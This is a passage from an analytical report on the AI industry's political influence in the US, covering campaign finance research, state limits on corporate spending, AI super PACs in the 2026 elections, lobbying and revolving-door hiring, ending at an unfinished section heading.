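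Dark money usually reaches elections through nonprofits. A company gives to a social-welfare group or a trade association, which either buys advertising itself or donates to a super PAC. The super PAC reports the nonprofit as its donor, so voters see a name such as "Americans for" something instead of the company's. Politics cannot be the nonprofit's primary purpose under the tax rules, but a large group can spend millions on it without breaking them. *Citizens United* upheld the disclosure rules by 8 votes to 1, partly because the majority expected shareholders and voters to see who was paying. CREW's *The problems Citizens United created support Hawaii's innovative solution* argues that the safeguards the Court counted on have failed, which is hard to dispute at least for dark money.

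### What campaign money achieves

*Citizens United* created something close to a natural experiment. Roughly half of the states had banned independent spending by corporations or unions in their own elections, and the ruling made those bans unenforceable. In *The Business of American Democracy* (2016), Klumpp, Mialon and Williams compared these states with those that had no ban, before and after 2010. They estimated that the ruling raised a Republican candidate's chance of winning a state house seat by about 4 percentage points on average, and by 10 or more in several states.

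The comparison removes national trends, such as the Republican wave of 2010, only if they were equally strong in both groups of states. The 2010 wave may not have been, since the states that lost their bans included Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin, where Republicans were gaining for other reasons too. The study also estimates how much the ruling helped one party. Many donors with different interests paid for that advantage, so the estimate does not show that any one of them could have chosen the winners.

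Experiments give a more direct measure of persuasion. Campaigns contact randomly chosen voters by mail, by phone or at the door, and researchers later ask these voters and an uncontacted group which candidate they support. Kalla and Broockman combined 49 such experiments, nine of them their own, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the effect on voters' choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Contact made months before the election sometimes changed minds, but the effect had faded by election day.

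Kalla and Broockman did find meaningful effects in primaries and ballot measure campaigns. In a general election, most people vote for their usual party, and a leaflet rarely changes that. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party and voters often know little else about them, so an advertisement can give voters new information. The experiments covered few television or online campaigns, where super PACs spend most of their money, and they measured persuasion, not turnout.

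The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Klumpp and colleagues measured the chance of winning. In a close race, very few votes can change that chance by several percentage points. They also studied state house races, where candidates are often little known and a modest sum can make a large difference. A firm that wanted to choose officials would therefore do best to spend on state legislative races and on primaries for safe seats, where the primary effectively decides who holds office. The AI industry's super PACs spent on several congressional primaries in 2026.

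Winning elections is a means to influencing policy, and the best-known study of that influence is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in national policy and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They then compared the results with the views of middle-income people, the views of people at the 90th percentile of income, and the positions of powerful interest groups. Once they accounted for the well-off and the interest groups, the views of middle-income people had almost no effect of their own.

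Enns disputed what this meant in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015). Middle-income and well-off Americans tend to favor the same proposals, so a government that followed only the well-off would usually give the middle what it wanted too. Using the same data, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%.

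Gilens replied that people who get what they want only because the rich happen to agree have no real power. He is right as a matter of democratic principle, but the critics weakened the popular conclusion from the study that America had become an oligarchy. The data are also a poor guide to what a billionaire or a single company can do, because someone at the 90th income percentile might be a dentist and the study did not measure campaign donations.

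One of its results bears on a firm's power over rules. The government made a change 45% of the time when about four in five well-off people favoured it, and 18% of the time when only one in five did. Even changes with broad support among the well-off failed more often than they passed, so anyone who wants Congress to do nothing starts with an advantage. An AI company would have that advantage when trying to prevent regulation, but not when trying to get its own bill passed.

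### Threatening to fund an opponent

All these studies look for the effects of recorded preferences or of money that was spent. Chamon and Kaplan's *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013) models the influence that interest groups gain by threatening to spend money. Economists had long wondered why these groups give so little to politicians when government decisions are worth so much to them. In the model, a group can offer a legislator a small donation for her support and also threaten to fund her opponent if she refuses. If she gives in, the group keeps most of its money, and the donations on record are only the visible part of its influence.

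The model predicts that a group will give to only one side in a race, and that groups seeking special favours will give mainly to candidates likely to win easily. Chamon and Kaplan found both patterns in donations to House candidates between 1984 and 1990. The patterns fit the theory but do not prove it, because donors might favour likely winners simply to gain access, and nobody has a record of the threats.

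Such a threat could be cheap, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose an AI firm wants 50 legislators to vote for a bill they dislike, and lets them know that it will spend $10 million to support the opponent of anyone who votes against it. Suppose also that this spending would lower a legislator's chance of re-election by 10 percentage points, and that each legislator would accept a loss of up to 4 points to vote as she prefers. If she thinks the firm will act with probability *p*, she expects a vote against the bill to lower her chance by 10 × *p* points. She therefore gives in whenever *p* is above 40%, so the threat can work even if she thinks the firm probably will not carry it out.

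Now suppose one legislator defects. The firm spends its $10 million against him and still gets 49 votes, at about $204,000 each. Carrying out the threat against all 50 would have cost $500 million. The public sees one expensive race, and a researcher who studies only that race will miss the other 49 legislators. The defector may keep his seat without doing the firm much harm, as long as his colleagues still believe he ran a serious risk of losing. If he wins easily, they may decide that they would lose only 3 points to the firm's spending, and the threat will stop working because they are willing to lose 4.

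Legislators can also defeat the threat by defecting together. If the firm has only $10 million, it can punish only one of them. Three defectors would each face a one-in-three chance of being the target, an expected loss of 3.3 points, and all three would be better off voting as they prefer. With $50 million the firm could punish five, and it would take 13 defectors to bring the expected loss below 4 points each. With more than $200 million it could punish over 20, and the expected loss would stay above 4 points even if all 50 defected together. A few hundred million dollars is a very large political budget, but a founder worth tens of billions could afford it.

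A rival donor weakens the threat in much the same way. Suppose another company promises to defend any legislator the firm attacks, and a dollar of defence cancels a dollar of attack. A promise of $7 million leaves the firm with a net $3 million, or 3 points, and legislators are again free to defy it. Like the threat, the promise costs nothing unless the firm attacks. The firm could raise its threat to $12 million, which restores a net 5 points, and the rival could then raise its promise. Each round makes the threat more expensive to carry out and less believable. But this protection depends on a rival that wants the opposite outcome, so if every AI company opposes the same safety rule, none of them will pay to protect the legislators who support it.

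The 10-point figure is the weak point of the example. Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that $10 million would often have a much smaller effect in a general election, though it could do more in a primary. But legislators' votes depend on what they believe the money can do, and many are cautious and have seen a colleague lose to an expensive campaign. A threat of this kind would affect two of the four tests, the choice of officials and control over rules. Evidence for it would have to come from legislators who change their position after an attack on someone else, because campaign finance records alone would show almost nothing.

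### State attempts to withdraw the power to spend

Montana and Hawaii are trying to get around *Citizens United* with a new legal theory. State law creates corporations and gives them powers, such as owning property and making contracts. Supporters argue that if a state never grants corporations the power to spend money on politics, it has not banned any speech, because they never had that power. This approach would also end dark money in Montana's politics, according to an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025), because the groups that supply it are themselves corporations.

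Montana's voters approved Initiative 194 on 3 November 2026 by 65% to 34%. Its sponsors had first proposed a constitutional amendment, but the state supreme court rejected it for making more than one change at a time, so they proposed an ordinary law instead (KPAX, *Montana Supreme Court rejects initiative on corporate political spending*). According to Ballotpedia, a company that breaks the law would lose its privileges to do business in the state, a much heavier penalty than a fine. The law exempts news corporations (Winger, 2026, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative That Prohibits Corporations from Spending*), and the 1912 law had a similar gap.

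The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it. Several conservative nonprofits and the state Republican Party sued in federal court on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result (The Free Speech Center, *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*, 2026). They argue that the initiative is simply a ban on speech. Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, agrees that it infringes free speech and will not defend it (O'Neil, *Knudsen won't defend I-194's constitutionality*, 16 November 2026). The initiative's sponsor has since asked to defend it instead (O'Brien, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*, 2026).

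Hawaii's legislature acted first, passing a similar law, Act 11, which Governor Josh Green signed in May 2026. It is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. Two federal lawsuits challenge it, one from a local think tank and one from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (Wing 2026, *Act 11 lawsuit tracker*). The same judge has both cases, and by mid-November she had not ruled in either. Hawaii's attorney general has defended the law so far, but her term ends on 7 December. Fukumoto (2026), in *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, urged state senators to ask the governor's nominee for the post where he stands on the law.

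The Montana and Hawaii laws will probably fail in court. Tom Moore, whose work at the Center for American Progress helped to inspire the Montana initiative, told the Montana Free Press that no court has ever required a state to give corporations the capacity to spend in politics. That may be literally true, but the *Citizens United* majority rejected a closely related argument when it held that a state may not make companies give up their First Amendment rights in return for the legal advantages of being a corporation. The Supreme Court also rejected Montana's last ban, and the Court of 2026 has been at least as hostile to limits on campaign money. In Maine, a federal judge has already blocked important parts of a narrower law, which covered companies under the influence of foreign governments (Erikson, 2026, *Free Speech For People's Statement on the Federal District Court*).

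Even if both laws survive, they would do little to limit election spending by the richest people in the AI industry, because they withhold a power from companies and other legal entities, not from individuals. *Buckley* would still protect a founder's right to spend a personal fortune on political advertising in either state.

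## The AI industry's super PACs in the 2026 elections

AI founders, investors and their allies spent about $79 million through super PACs on the 2026 congressional elections. Most of it went through two rival networks: Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, and shares a strategist with it.

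### Fairshake and Sherrod Brown

Fairshake's main funders were the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and favoured strict rules for crypto. Brown lost, and Fairshake said his defeat was "thanks to our efforts." Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career."

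Fairshake's share of the credit for Brown's defeat is doubtful. Brown lost by less than four percentage points in a state that Donald Trump carried by eleven, so he might well have lost without Fairshake's spending. But the claim that Fairshake defeated him was useful to the industry even if it was wrong, because other legislators had to decide how much of it to believe.

In 2026 Brown ran again, in a special election for the Ohio seat JD Vance gave up to become vice president. Crypto groups spent $64 million to oppose him and support the Republican, Jon Husted, but Brown won. Molly White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that Fairshake's leverage in Congress comes largely from legislators' fear of it, and that they now have less reason to fear it. This is probably right, but Democrats also did well nationally and won control of Congress, as Chow (2026) reports in *How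 AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Fairshake's defeat is therefore hard to interpret, as was its victory in 2024, when Republicans did well in Ohio.

The AI networks copied Fairshake's strategy of building a large reserve of money, attacking a few prominent opponents, and financially supporting allies in both parties.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with pledges of around $100 million. Nearly all the money it has reported came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC, according to Tech Policy Press.

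The network's main aim is a single federal law on AI that would override stricter state laws. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, thinks the network's founders were reacting to Anthropic, which had supported several California AI bills. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes him as doubting that "any of this would have happened" otherwise.

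Leading the Future passes money to one super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. This lets it tell each party's voters what they want to hear. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), which analysed more than 300 online advertising campaigns, found that Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA." An American Mission advertisement promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior." According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the Gober advertisement never directly mentioned AI, and the closest it came was a reference to investing in technology to defeat China.

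In mid-October, a third super PAC, Building the Future, began running advertisements for supporters of data centres. The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which campaigns against strict regulation and does not have to name its donors.

No donations from OpenAI itself to the network appear in the filings, and Brockman has said that he donated in a personal capacity. Some OpenAI employees rejected this distinction and criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In June 2026 the company said publicly that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI." Ten days later Brockman told staff that the super PAC had become a distraction and that he had no plans to give more, although Leading the Future had been expecting another $25 million from the couple that year. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that a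 group of employees then pledged more than $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, an opposing super PAC.

### Public First and Meta's committees

Public First appeared a few months after Leading the Future and was created to oppose it. It also has one super PAC for each party (Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans) and an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action.

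In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against regulation, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). The company's terms forbid spending the money on elections, and a spokesman said the group could use it only to educate the public about AI policy, though news reports often describe it as paying for the network's campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network $1 million of his own money.

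The restriction matters less than it seems to, because a group that receives $20 million for public education can move its other donations to campaigning. Voters cannot check whether Public First Action did this, because it does not publish its donors. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the group says its donors include employees of OpenAI, Google and X. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted in the spring of 2026 that nobody had publicly identified the source of the money Public First's super PACs were spending. The network that favours regulating AI is therefore no better on disclosure than the one that opposes it.

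Both also support some rules, including protections for children online. They differ most over federal preemption. Public First opposes a federal law that would cancel state protections without adequately replacing them.

Meta stayed out of both networks and set up its own committees for state elections. It started a California committee in August 2025 and a national one, the American Technology Excellence Project, a month later. It then added the Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats. Press reports in February 2026 put its planned spending at about $65 million. Of all the industry's political efforts, Meta's comes closest to a single firm trying to choose officials, because the company is spending its own money and doesn't need anyone else to agree on candidates.

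### The Delaware companies

Super PACs must report their donors and the recipients of their spending. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a group that favours tighter campaign finance rules, complained to the Federal Election Commission that Leading the Future's two party arms, Think Big and American Mission, were hiding whom they paid. According to the group's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, 96.8% of Think Big's spending had gone to a new company called Lantern Production Consultants, and 94.4% of American Mission's had gone to another new company, Summit Ridge Media Group.

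Lantern and Summit Ridge were registered in Delaware on the same day, a few weeks before the advertising began. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that both gave mail centres as their addresses. By late October the payments had reached $21.3 million to Lantern and $17.4 million to Summit Ridge, according to an investigation by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

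The payments went to suppliers, so they did not conceal the network's donors. The complaint alleges that the two companies passed the work to established consultants and advertising firms that did not want to be named. Such firms usually work for only one party, and may have feared losing clients if they openly worked for a network that supports both. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The commission has not ruled on the complaint because it still lacks the four members it needs to act. NOTUS, a news site, reported in May that the commission already had a backlog of hundreds of cases.

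### How much the industry spent

Published totals for the AI industry's spending range from $29 million to $250 million, mainly because they cover different groups and dates.

| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | November | Crypto and AI super PACs together |
| Over $180 million | September | Donations by AI companies and rich individuals to super PACs and nonprofits |
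| $79 million | 4 November | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $50.7 million | Late October | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
| $37.6 million | Early December | Leading the Future's network alone, 50 races |
| Over $29 million | Late October | Groups that favour the AI industry |

The $79 million is the best single figure for federal elections. It comes from Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, and *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) also uses it. It is consistent with the $250 million total, of which White attributes about $170 million to crypto. It excludes Meta's spending on state elections and any spending by the nonprofits on issue campaigns.

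*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) gives a higher figure, $180 million, because it counts what donors gave, much of which had not gone to candidates' races. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives a lower figure, $29 million, which seems to include only spending in support of candidates. Citation Needed's tracker page on the network, *Leading the Future*, shows $29.4 million spent supporting candidates and another $8.2 million spent opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores.

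Leading the Future's fundraising figures show a similar gap. In April it announced that it and its affiliates had collected more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but its super PACs have reported only about $81 million in donations. The nonprofit's undisclosed money and pledges such as the Brockmans' second $25 million may account for some of the difference. A group that wants to frighten legislators also has a reason to announce the larger number.

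By late June, groups that favoured AI regulation had spent nearly $28 million on the elections, compared with $22 million by their opponents. More than half of the $28 million went to one primary in Manhattan.

### The Bores race

New York state assembly member Alex Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, a safe Democratic seat. Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against him. Estimates of the support he received range from about $13 million to $19 million, depending on whether they count only Public First or every group that favours AI safety. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million on the race, the most expensive House primary of the year.

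Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won 39% of the vote. Leading the Future had wanted Bores to lose, so by the usual measure it succeeded. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

It is also unclear whether the attacks made Bores lose. Lasher was the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, had given $10 million to help him. In the spending over AI, Bores's backers outspent his opponents but lost the seat, and those opponents got a congressman who disagrees with them. Bores told The Intercept that the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue.

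### The general election

After June the networks became much more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) compared federal records with independent race ratings and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The two main networks had spent about $59 million by then, so 5% would be roughly $3 million. The final share was probably a little higher, since Leading the Future's general-election spending rose from $7.4 million in late October to about $10 million by the end, though most of that also went to safe seats.

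White's first results article, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), reports that nearly three-quarters of the money went to competitive races. This figure looks contradictory because it includes crypto spending. Most of the money counted as going to competitive races is the $64 million that crypto groups spent in Ohio.

Leading the Future spent heavily in only one close general election, backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Estimates of the network's spending on Graham range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, and the highest is probably the most complete because it is the latest. The table shows this race and others in which at least one of the AI groups was involved.

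| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.2m against Bores (Leading the Future); about $15m for him (Public First) | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8m for Graham (Leading the Future), by election day | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Leading the Future) | Flint conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary (Leading the Future); $612,000 against her in the general election (Guardrails Alliance) | Buckhout won the primary and lost the general election |
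| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Leading the Future); $857,000 for Scott Singer (Public First) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Colorado 8th | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Public First) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (Public First) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Alabama 2nd | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary (Public First) | Marques won the primary and lost the general election |

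Leading the Future's side won one of its four general elections in the table, and Public First's side won two of its four. A third group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republicans for the Senate in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost. In Florida, the two main networks fought each other again, with the industry's side helping the Democrat and the safety side helping the Republican.

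Several observers concluded that AI money had become a liability for candidates. Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, said the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres. About three-quarters of likely voters polled in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had help from an AI super PAC. However, the Guardrails Alliance paid for that poll, and people often tell pollsters they dislike big donors and then vote for their usual party.

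The losses in November are weak evidence that AI money repelled voters, since nearly all the losing candidates were Republicans in a Democratic year. Other rich donors did badly too. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that two billionaires, Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson, lost their own races. South Carolina offers the best evidence of a backlash against AI in particular, because Andrews made Graham's links to data centres part of her campaign.

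### Claims of success

Fairshake's spokesman told an industry newsletter that its side had won 86 of the 93 races it spent in, or about 92%. White separated the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost.

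A success rate like Fairshake's is easy to produce. If a group spends $60 million in one close race and loses, but gives $100,000 to each of nine candidates who are certain to win, it can advertise a 90% success rate even though it spent nearly all of its money on the race it lost. The small gifts may be worth making because they please people who are about to hold office, but they don't show whether the group can decide an election.

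Leading the Future's early victories have the same weakness. In March, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) counted Buckhout's nomination in North Carolina among them, but she lost in November. The super PAC network announced another $1.5 million for Flint and two other Republicans in districts that Fox News described as reliably Republican, but Flint lost his. In the Illinois primaries, the AI and crypto industries "spent big and lost often", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026).

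Public First called November's results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" but said less about its own record. Most of the Republicans that either network supported in close races lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), and Public First spent more on Bores than on any other candidate.

White's tracker offers a fairer test because it separates competitive races from safe ones. It counts a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report, a newsletter that forecasts elections, rated it a toss-up or leaning to one party in late October. Citation Needed's *Elections* explains that a group typically achieves its goal when a candidate it supported wins or one it opposed loses. This rule is sensible for comparing hundreds of races, but it would count the Bores race as a success for Leading the Future, even though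 the congressman who won has much the same views on AI as Bores.

Even in close races, the results don't show how much the spending helped, because a winner might have won anyway and a loser might have lost by more without it. The results are consistent with the experiments on campaigning, which found larger effects in primaries than in general elections. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million backed winners. In competitive general elections, Fairshake's preferred candidate won one race out of four.

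### Influence without victories

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The general election had not yet taken place, so he could only judge by the primaries and the bad publicity. The admission was unusual because OpenAI's president had been one of the largest donors, but it was also convenient for the company, which had spent months trying to distance itself from Leading the Future.

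Whether the money worked depends on what its donors wanted. If they wanted a friendlier Congress, they got little. They may also have wanted to make legislators afraid to support regulation, which the spending can do even when the donors' preferred candidate loses. Molly White told NPR before the New York primary that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs were mainly "sending a message to other candidates" (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Kovacevich made the same point about both networks, saying that Leading the Future was warning politicians not to regulate AI without consulting the industry, and Public First was promising to support those who did.

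So far there is little sign that the warning was effective. Lasher saw a rival face $8 million of attacks over AI and still adopted that rival's position. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described candidates who wanted AI safety rules as "far from silenced" after the June primaries. But these are the politicians who spoke up, and a candidate who quietly dropped AI regulation from a platform, or a state legislator who decided not to sponsor a bill like Bores's, would not attract the same attention. Votes in the new Congress will be a better test of whether the warning worked.

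Spending on safe seats may also matter more now than it did on election night. Most of the candidates Leading the Future helped in the general election are now in Congress, and they know it supported them. Donors tied to AI companies also gave directly to both parties' House leaders: $108,887 to Mike Johnson, the Republican, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat. Neither man needed the money to keep his seat. Such donations probably buy access, and because they go to both parties, that access could survive a change of majority.

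Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million, enough to attack two or three more candidates on the scale of its campaign against Bores, so it can still make threats in 2028. But its donors can leave. The Brockmans stopped giving after criticism from inside and outside OpenAI, and the Guardrails Alliance claims that this pressure was the cause. If so, a company's employees can weaken a threat that legislators have to take seriously, at least when the company depends on them as heavily as an AI developer does.

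### Could one firm choose officials?

No AI company came close to choosing the members of Congress in 2026. The largest network was a coalition in which Andreessen and Horowitz, who invest in many companies, gave twice as much as the Brockmans. OpenAI's leaders eventually disowned it. Anthropic prohibited the use of its largest donation in elections, and the network it supported spent more on a losing candidate than on any other. The two sides' spending also partly cancelled out, which would not happen if a dominant firm had no rival willing to pay for the opposing campaign.

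The sums were also small. The AI industry's super PACs spent $79 million, less than 1% of the more than $10 billion in political advertising projected for the 2026 elections, according to a forecast cited by the Campaign Legal Center. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, and either could spend ten times as much with little effect on its finances. The 2026 results are therefore a poor guide to what a company could do if it were willing to spend several billion dollars to control Congress.

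Brown's victory in Ohio suggests that even very heavy spending can fail when voters know both candidates well and the national mood favours the other side. Safe-seat primaries and state legislative races remain easier to influence, and Meta has already begun spending at the state level.

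## Lobbying, revolving-door hiring and personal connections

Companies can influence officials no matter who wins elections. They hire former officials who can get them access to current ones, their executives and investors take government posts, and they supply technical knowledge that the government lacks. AI companies now do all of this. Research on political connections suggests that a company's most valuable connection may be to a single official who has wide discretion in an emergency.

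### What the companies spend on lobbying

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, and Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. The table shows what the main AI companies spent on federal lobbying of all kinds in the first half of 2026. The first-quarter figures come from Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies. The second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

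| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1m | $5.99m |
| Google | $4.1m | $3.57m |
| Microsoft | $2.6m | $2.69m |
| Anthropic | $1.6m | $1.97m |
| Nvidia | $1.3m | $1.25m |
| OpenAI | $1.0m | $1.2m |

Meta's lobbying spending has barely changed. It spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), which brings its total for the first nine months of 2026 to about $19 million. It spent slightly more in the same months of 2025, including $8 million in the first quarter (Axios 2025, for the first-half figures). Much of that money had little to do with AI, because Meta also lobbies on children's online safety, misinformation and trade.

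The growth in lobbying spending has come from the newer companies. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. POGO's totals are higher than those in the table, so they are more useful for showing the trend than for comparing companies.

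These sums are still small. Anthropic spent less than half as much on six months of lobbying as Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores in one congressional primary. But Tech Oversight counted 307 lobbyists working for just six technology companies in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Congress has at least 99 AI bills before it that they could lobby on.

The totals also leave out a good deal of influence. People who spend less than a fifth of their time working for a client on lobbying do not have to register, and Draca, an economist who studies lobbying, has investigated the "shadow" lobbyists who never appear in the records. The records also do not show personal access. Elon Musk has had far better access to the president than one would guess from the $190,000 of lobbying that X, his social network, reported in the first quarter of 2026.

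### Hiring former officials

A former official knows how an agency works and also knows the people in it. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) estimates how much of lobbyists' income depends on the people they know by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists brought in immediately fell by 24% and did not recover. The drop was larger if the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees.

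A lobbyist still knows how the Senate works after a senator retires, so the lost revenue must have depended on the connection to that senator. The other 76% may have paid for expertise or for other contacts. The study shows what clients were willing to pay for access, but not whether the access changed any laws. It also shows how quickly a connection can lose value, which is a problem for a company that wants lasting power.

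AI companies have dealt with this partly by hiring from both parties. Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the government's AI Safety Institute under Joe Biden, and Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council. In 2026 it added Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term, to its board. Paul Nakasone, who led the National Security Agency under both presidents, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, shortly after leaving the agency. Meta made Dina Powell McCormick, another former Trump adviser, its president.

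The law restricts former officials only lightly. They may never represent a company to the government on a specific contract or case that they worked on in office. Senior officials must also wait a year before lobbying their old department, and the most senior officials and former senators must wait two years. But these rules mostly cover direct contact. A former official can usually join a company the day after leaving office and tell its lobbyists whom to call and what to say.

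### Company people in office

People also move from the industry into government. Under Biden, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the AI Safety Institute. Under Trump, Michael Kratsios went from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, to lead the White House science office, and Sriram Krishnan went from Andreessen Horowitz to advise on AI. Trump also nominated Michael Obadal, an employee of the defence technology company Anduril, to be the Army's second-highest civilian official.

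The most important case is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's "AI and crypto czar" in 2025. Federal criminal law bars executive branch officials other than the president and vice president from working on matters that would affect their own finances. The ban covers contracts and rules aimed at a single industry, but generally not broad policies that affect many kinds of business. The official who appoints someone can waive the ban by finding that the person's financial interest is too small to affect their judgement. The rule's main weakness is that the people who want an adviser often decide whether the adviser's investments matter.

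Sacks received waivers for both crypto and AI. The crypto waiver came a month after Trump fired the head of the Office of Government Ethics (The Lever, *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*). By then, Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to Weiss (2025). He had also sold his stakes in Amazon, Meta and Musk's xAI. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with links to AI (Michigan Public, *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, 2025).

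Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert quoted by the station, called Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance." Sacks replied that the ethics office had approved them and that the job had cost him a lot of money. A person can lose money by selling some assets and still have a strong interest in policies that raise the value of the rest.

Sacks was also a "special government employee", a part-time category that allows 130 days of work in any 365. Senator Warren's office (2025) asked in September whether he had exceeded the limit. He left the post in March 2026, saying his time had run out, and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Reuters. The limit is weak because an administration can reappoint someone who has reached it, as the newsletter Bankless notes. An order by Biden had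 required his appointees to stay out of matters involving their former employers for two years, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

Sacks's career in government shows that an investor can shape policy on an industry he has invested in. It is weaker evidence that one company can choose officials, because his investments were spread over hundreds of firms and he sold his shares in several of the largest. He also did not always get his way. The White House repeatedly shelved his proposal to override state AI laws before Trump signed an order on it in December 2025.

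This kind of influence depends on who is in government. For about eight months in 2026, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles coordinated AI policy across the government. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* described her departure as leaving a void. Any company that had relied on its relationship with Wiles had to build a new one with someone else.

### What a connection is worth

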